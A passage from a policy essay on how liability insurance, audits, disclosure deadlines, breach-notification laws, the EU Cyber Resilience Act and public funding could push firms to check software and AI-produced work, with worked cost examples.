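Weil would instead make AI developers buy liability insurance. Insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk and lose customers if they overestimated it. They could hire the same experts a verifier would and make cover conditional on safety improvements. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, so it would not have to judge which AI models were safe.

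Compulsory insurance would cover developers that otherwise go uninsured because they could never pay for the worst harm, but they could still choose the least demanding insurer, as companies did with cyber insurance. Weil accepts that bearing the risk is not enough, and wants customers to keep a share of each loss and insurers to hold enough capital.

Lax insurance can stay profitable for years when losses are rare. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million in harm. A fair annual premium is $1 million, but a careless insurer charges half that. It has a 90% chance of collecting $5 million over ten years without a claim. To tell whether this insurer holds enough capital, a regulator has to know roughly how likely the harm is, so the government needs more expertise than Weil suggests.

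For the most extreme risks, Weil agrees that insurance fails, because the insurer could not pay either. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He also suggests that all leading developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, as US nuclear operators do.

The two proposals are compatible. Hadfield and Freedman expect insurers to charge verified developers less, and Weil would let an insurer hire an independent verifier. The verifier would then answer to a company that loses money if the verifier misses a danger. This arrangement should work best where claims are frequent enough to expose bad assessments quickly.

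### What a certificate covers

Both proposals mainly concern developers and the safety of their systems, not individual pieces of work such as the billing program. Most company audits have the same limit. An auditor may confirm that the software firm has a rule requiring tests without looking at the billing program's tests.

The Gujarat auditors were supposed to measure the pollution from each factory. An auditor of AI-produced work could likewise thoroughly check a random sample of a firm's finished programs. If a thorough check costs $30,000, checking one program in five costs an average of $6,000 per finished program. The firm's insurer or customers, rather than the firm, could choose and pay the auditor.

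Repeating the auditor's checks is harder for AI-produced work than for smoke. The engineering colleges could measure the same pollutants at the same place, but two experts may disagree about whether a consultancy report is sound. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI-written code, the insurer could plant known faults in some programs before the auditor sees them, and pay the auditor according to how many it finds. But someone has to think of the faults first, so this would work better for common coding errors than for a mistake about one supplier's tariff.

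## Do disclosure duties, security rules and public funding lead to more checking?

Governments can also push firms to check their work without waiting for anyone to sue. They can make firms disclose failures, set rules for how firms develop software, or pay for checking tools that everyone can use.

Vendors probably patch flaws sooner when they face publicity, although the main evidence is more than 20 years old. The EU's new security rules are too recent to judge, and the US has dropped its main rule for companies that sell software to the government. Shared funding has improved some widely used programs and paid for good checking tools. Almost none of these policies yet covers ordinary errors in AI-produced work.

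### Setting a date for publication

Someone who finds a flaw can tell only the vendor, tell everyone, or tell the vendor and set a date for publication. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model the choice of date. A faster patch costs the vendor more, and the vendor bears only part of its users' losses, so it usually patches later than is best for society. Publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, which increases users' losses and therefore the amount the vendor bears. A deadline can lead the vendor to patch sooner to avoid those losses, and if the patch arrives in time, the attacks don't happen.

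Suppose a patch costs $1 million divided by the number of weeks the vendor takes to write it. The flaw costs users $100,000 a week while it is secret and $400,000 a week if it is public and has no patch. The vendor bears 10% of those losses and chooses the cheapest date for itself:

| When the flaw becomes public | Weeks until the patch | Cost of the patch | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
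| Never | 10 | $100,000 | $1 million | $1.1 million |
| Immediately | 5 | $200,000 | $2 million | $2.2 million |
| After 2 weeks | 5 | $200,000 | $1.4 million | $1.6 million |
| After 5 weeks | 5 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 |

With a five-week deadline, taking a sixth week would save the vendor $33,000 on the patch but cost it $40,000, so it finishes on time. If the flaw is published immediately, the vendor patches it just as quickly, but the outcome is worse than under secrecy because attackers have five weeks to use the flaw. The best date for society would be just over three weeks in, but the vendor would miss a deadline that short.

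A disclosure deadline harms users if the vendor cannot work faster. If a volunteer project needs ten weeks to fix a flaw regardless of the deadline, publishing the flaw after five adds $1.5 million to users' losses. This may be why several open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

Arora, Telang and Xu also show that a longer deadline does not always lead to a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off a feature, the best deadline is shorter. The case for publication is stronger still for ordinary errors in AI-produced work, because no attacker is waiting to exploit them. A household that hears about the billing fault can check its account before the supplier cuts off its power.

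### Did vendors patch faster?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, found that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch 137% more likely to do so at any given moment, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), reports that disclosure multiplied this chance by nearly two and a half, which is probably the same result, since 137% more is 2.37 times as much. If the chance were a steady 1% a day without disclosure, the average wait for a patch would be 100 days, and disclosure would cut it to about 42.

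Secret flaws and published ones are hard to compare because they differ in other ways. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data on flaws from 2001 to 2003 that Arora and colleagues had made available. In the raw figures, published flaws went unpatched for longer than secret ones. The post suggests that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and that vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, it concludes that patches took 35% longer when the flaw was secret, or 63% longer in a revised model.

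The 35% figure appears to be reversed. The model estimates how quickly patches arrive, so its positive average effect for secret flaws means that their patches came sooner. For a flaw of average severity, its coefficients imply vendors patched secret flaws at 2.8 times the rate of published ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. Only the 2003 result is consistent with the findings of Arora and colleagues. The model also fits the data poorly, as the post acknowledges, and Arora and colleagues got consistent results from a second public dataset. Disclosure probably did speed up patches, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers adjust for the kinds of flaw that stay secret.

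More recent figures come from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products and normally publishes them after 90 days. It reported in 2022 that vendors had fixed 93% of the 376 flaws it had found since 2019. Fixes took an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Project Zero had no comparison group without a deadline, and most of the flaws were in products from large companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Google, which have the staff to respond. Most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched in November 2026, although its reports also normally carry a 90-day limit.

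Vendors may also respond to the prospect of regulation. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, found that vendors patched faster when under pressure from legislation. Vendors also fixed flaws that could expose or alter data faster than flaws that could only make a system unavailable.

### Telling people about stolen data

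Every US state requires companies to tell people when a breach may have exposed their data. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* argues that bad publicity makes companies bear more of the cost of a breach, which gives them a reason to prevent it. People who are told can also protect themselves, for example by watching their bank accounts.

US states passed breach disclosure laws at different times, so researchers could compare states with and without one. An early version of the best-known study covered 2002 to 2007 and found that the laws reduced identity theft by about 2%. The 2011 version, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti), extended the data to 2009 and found a 6.1% reduction in identity theft caused by breaches. Breaches caused up to 35% of known identity thefts, so the later estimate amounts to at most about 2% of all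 identity theft.

Even a small effect could be worthwhile. Identity theft cost US companies and consumers $56 billion in 2005. If breaches caused 35% of that, a 6.1% reduction would save about $1.2 billion a year. The true effect could be larger than the estimate, because breach letters may lead people to discover and report thefts they would otherwise have missed.

It is still unclear whether data breach notification laws work, according to *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024). One reason may be that the laws differ so much. A later evaluation, described in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, separates them by whether companies must also tell regulators, who can enforce the law, and how likely harm must be before a company has to tell anyone.

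None of these studies measured how much checking companies did. A fall in identity theft could come entirely from customers who froze their credit after receiving a breach notice. A notification law also gives a company no reason to look for breaches it has not noticed.

### Would firms report errors in AI work?

Some laws require reports about AI systems themselves. California makes the largest developers report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, to a state office within 15 days. The EU's AI Act contains a similar duty for serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, but that duty does not apply yet. Neither law would normally cover the billing program, because an AI system wrote the program but is not part of it.

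Voluntary collections fill part of the gap. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, gathers cases mainly from news reports, and Charlotin's database gathers them from court decisions. Both miss errors that firms find and fix quietly, although other firms might learn the most from those.

Liability would discourage firms from complying with a duty to report such errors. Suppose the billing firm discovers its fault and would owe $200,000 if the households found out. If there is a 10% chance that they will find out anyway, silence has an expected cost of $20,000, while reporting costs $200,000. The penalty for hiding the error would have to exceed $1.8 million for reporting to cost the firm less.

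US aviation encourages people to report mistakes by protecting those who do. Since 1976, pilots and air-traffic controllers have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. A similar scheme for AI-produced work could collect useful warnings, but only if it protected the reports and left victims free to claim compensation for harm.

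### What the EU requires of software makers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for most software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must comply with most of it from 11 December 2027. They must assess a product's security risks, test it regularly, fix flaws without delay and normally support it for at least five years. They may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and its default settings must be secure (Danish Standards, *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements*, 2025).

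These rules reverse the old practice of selling first and fixing later. Regulators can act before anyone suffers harm, and they can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. But a firm will respond only if it expects an inspection. Suppose a comparable law required tests of the billing program. The tests cost an extra $20,000 and save the firm $6,000 in damages, so an expected fine of $14,000 would persuade it to run them. If the firm could pay no more than $200,000, the chance of a fine would have to be about 7%, however high the legal maximum.

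The Act also lets manufacturers assess most products themselves. Its ban on selling products with known flaws gives them a reason not to look for flaws, and the duty to test offsets this only if someone examines the quality of the tests. For a program made for one business customer, the contract can waive the requirements for secure default settings and free updates. The billing firm could therefore avoid these requirements if its customer agreed, although the households would have no say.

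### The first months of reporting

One part of the Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. The duty also covers products already on the market. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller account within 72 hours. ENISA normally receives each report at the same time as a national response team, which passes it on to other countries where the product is available.

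The final report on an exploited flaw is due 14 days after a patch or other remedy becomes available, so this deadline does not make the manufacturer write a patch. The reports also create less publicity than the disclosures that Arora and colleagues studied, so they help attackers less but also put less pressure on the vendor. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that manufacturers must inform affected users according to the risk, but do not have to announce the flaw publicly.

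There is no evidence yet on whether the duty makes vendors patch faster. In late October, ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page gave no count of the reports received, and the first report on trends is not due until September 2028. In *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, Markovic (2026) describes a basic first version in which companies have to enter each notification through a web form and nobody can yet report a near miss voluntarily.

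The duty might cover some faults that involve no attacker. ENISA defines a security incident as one that harms a product's ability to protect the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or functions. A faulty update like CrowdStrike's would probably qualify, because that update made millions of computers unavailable. The billing program lost payment records, so a regulator could argue that it failed to protect the integrity of data. If the program had kept every record but applied the wrong price, that argument would be much weaker.

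### What the rules cost small firms and volunteers

Complying with a rule, like checking, is expensive for a firm with only one customer to share the cost. In the billing example, adding tests to the engineer's reading reduces the total cost of checking and harm from $50,000 to $40,000. If a rule required the tests and $15,000 of paperwork, the total would be $55,000. The firm would do the right checks, but society would be $5,000 worse off than with the reading alone.

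Small firms expect to struggle with the Cyber Resilience Act. ENISA surveyed them in February and March for its *SME CRA Survey Report* (2026). According to the European Commission's *ENISA SME CRA survey report* page, more than 70% of respondents wanted practical help such as technical guidance and document templates. They named budget, staff and time as the main obstacles. The smallest firms scored consistently lower than medium-sized ones, and the weakest areas were responding to incidents and looking after products throughout their life. The Act requires small firms to report but exempts them from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

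Templates could help a firm that knows what to do but lacks time to write it down. They could also help a firm produce a convincing file without doing the tests, and AI can now fill one in within minutes. Regulators will learn more by running a few tests themselves than by reading the file.

Many developers know little about the Cyber Resilience Act. The Linux Foundation's *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness Report* (2026) surveyed 843 people and found that awareness had not improved since the previous year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* reports that two-thirds were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with the Act, including 72% of those in the US and Canada. The Act cannot change the behaviour of developers who have never heard of it, though some of them may never need to comply.

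The Act mostly spares volunteers who publish free software without trying to make money from it. Organisations that support such software for commercial use, which the Act calls stewards, have lighter duties and do not face fines. Their reporting duty begins in December 2027. A company that builds a free library into its product must check the library, report any flaw it finds to the maintainers and share its repair if it has written one. This could reduce free riding, because the company must do some of the work instead of waiting for a volunteer. It could also lead to an overworked volunteer receiving hundreds of questions from companies that need documentation for their records.

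### How the US dropped its security declarations

A government can also set conditions as a customer. After attackers used software from SolarWinds to enter US government networks in 2020, the Biden administration began to require declarations from software suppliers. A senior person at each supplier had to sign a standard form stating that the company followed secure development practices, such as using automated tools to look for flaws. Vendors usually sell the same code to everyone, so better checks for the government would also have protected private customers.

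The requirement did not last long. The Trump administration withdrew a plan to write the form into federal purchasing rules, then in January 2026 ended agencies' duty to collect it (Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026). In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) told agencies that the old policy had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". Agencies may still use the form, ask for a list of a program's components or write their own requirements.

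Vought gives no figures to support the criticism, but it is plausible. Signing the form is equally easy whether or not a company follows the practices, so without inspections a signature separates careful suppliers from careless ones only if the careless ones fear prosecution for lying. Under the replacement, suppliers may face different demands from each agency, which would add to their paperwork, and an agency with little expertise may demand nothing, whereas the old form at least required every supplier to ask its engineers what they did.

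### Records and labels for AI-produced work

Courts have tried similar declarations for AI. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. A federal appeals court considered a comparable rule and dropped it in 2024. Lawyers in federal courts already certify, by signing a filing, that they have made a reasonable inquiry. Many have still signed filings that contained invented citations, so a second declaration is unlikely to achieve much.

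A record of a check is useful if it is hard to produce without doing the check. A court could require a link to every decision a filing cites, because an invented decision has no page to link to. This requirement would not catch real decisions cited for points they do not support. The electricity supplier could ask for the billing program's test inputs and results and rerun a few of the tests. It would learn much less from a statement that the program "passed all tests".

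Government buyers could do the same for consultancy reports. If looking up a reference takes five minutes, checking all 150 references in a report takes 12.5 hours. At A$100 an hour, that costs A$1,250, or 0.3% of the A$440,000 that the Australian government paid Deloitte. Checking a random 20 would cost less than A$200. If a tenth of the references did not exist, that smaller check would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of them.

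Labels are weaker than records because they show only that AI was involved, not whether anyone checked the result. By April 2026, nearly all the flaw reports that cURL received involved AI, including the good ones, so a label would not have helped Stenberg choose which to read first. People also avoid labels that count against them, as cURL found when it asked for declarations of AI use.

The EU's AI Act requires a label on AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A publisher that wants to avoid the label therefore has a reason to review the text, but a quick glance is enough unless the regulator asks what the reviewer did. The exception may still help people harmed by the text, because it leaves a named person or company responsible.

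### Why shared checks need shared money

Some of the benefit of checking goes to firms that did not pay for it, as in Catalini and colleagues' model. A test suite, a proof tool or a list of known errors is close to a public good, because one firm's use leaves just as much for others and it is hard to exclude firms that don't pay. Suppose tests covering every common kind of tariff change would cost $500,000 to write and save each of 200 software firms $10,000. The firms would save $2 million in total, but none would fund the tests alone because its own savings would be far less than the cost.

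If a company wrote the tests and sold them for $8,000, a firm that would save only $5,000 by using them wouldn't buy them, even though another copy would cost almost nothing to provide. Public funding avoids this loss, but the funder has to guess which tools are worth building, and it learns less from its mistakes than a company that has to find customers.

### What money for open-source security achieved

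In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free program that protected much of the web's traffic. OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Large technology companies then set up a common fund that paid for full-time developers. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) found that by the end of 2016 monthly code changes had tripled, the code had become simpler, and the project had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Heartbleed also brought attention and volunteers, so money does not explain all of the improvement.

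Walden's result suggests that the number of reported flaws is a poor measure of whether such funding works. OpenSSL had few known flaws before Heartbleed because few people were looking for them, so a funder that rewarded projects for having few reported flaws would have rewarded OpenSSL while it was being neglected.

Companies provided the money, which shows that free riding is not complete, but they did so only after a disaster. Germany has since set up a public agency, now called the Sovereign Tech Agency, to fund the maintenance of widely used open-source software. Before a crisis, it can pay for the dull work that donors tend to overlook.

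DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a competition in which teams built AI systems to find and patch flaws planted in open-source programs. In the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. The three winning teams received $8.5 million, and the competitors agreed to release their systems for anyone to use. Since the organisers knew where the planted flaws were, they could measure what each system missed, which is rarely possible with a commercial reviewer.

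The scoring gave more points for patching a flaw than for finding one. That matters because a tool that only finds flaws can add to the maintainers' backlog, as happened with many of Anthropic's reports. Someone still has to read even an automatic patch before it goes into the program.

Proof tools can bring large benefits too. Inria, France's public research institute for computing, developed CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof that most of its steps preserve the meaning of a program. A compiler turns a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested 11 compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. The tests found errors in CompCert's unproved parts, but its proved parts showed none of the kinds of errors found in the corresponding parts of other compilers.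 CompCert was developed with public money and is free for research, but not for most commercial use.

### Public tools for checking AI-produced work

The closest existing public tools help check code and mathematics. The systems from DARPA's competition can examine AI-written code as easily as human-written code, and Lean is free. These tools don't cover the billing fault, because no public tool includes a particular supplier's rules for handling a change of tariff. An industry body or energy regulator could publish an exact description of standard tariffs, with tests, and leave each firm to add its own exceptions.

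Public tests can also become less useful. If an AI developer trains its model on them, the model may learn the answers without becoming more reliable, and a firm that runs the tests will be too confident in its work. A funder could keep some tests secret and run them on request, which would keep those tests useful but cost more and require firms to trust the funder with their code.

A shared database of errors may be the most useful addition, because the same AI model can put the same fault into thousands of programs. The US government already funds a similar database for software security, the CVE list, which gives each publicly known flaw a number so that everyone can tell whether they have it. An entry for AI-produced work could describe the mistake, name the model that made it and include a test that reveals it. If one firm discovered the tariff fault, the others could then find it in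 their own programs before any household lost power.

A database of AI errors needs steady funding and people to sort the entries. In April 2025 the contract to run the CVE list of software vulnerabilities came within a day of expiring before the US government extended it for 11 months. If anyone could submit an AI error without evidence, the database would attract AI-written junk like the reports cURL received. Requiring a test that reproduces each error would keep most of the junk out and let a computer do the first round of sorting.
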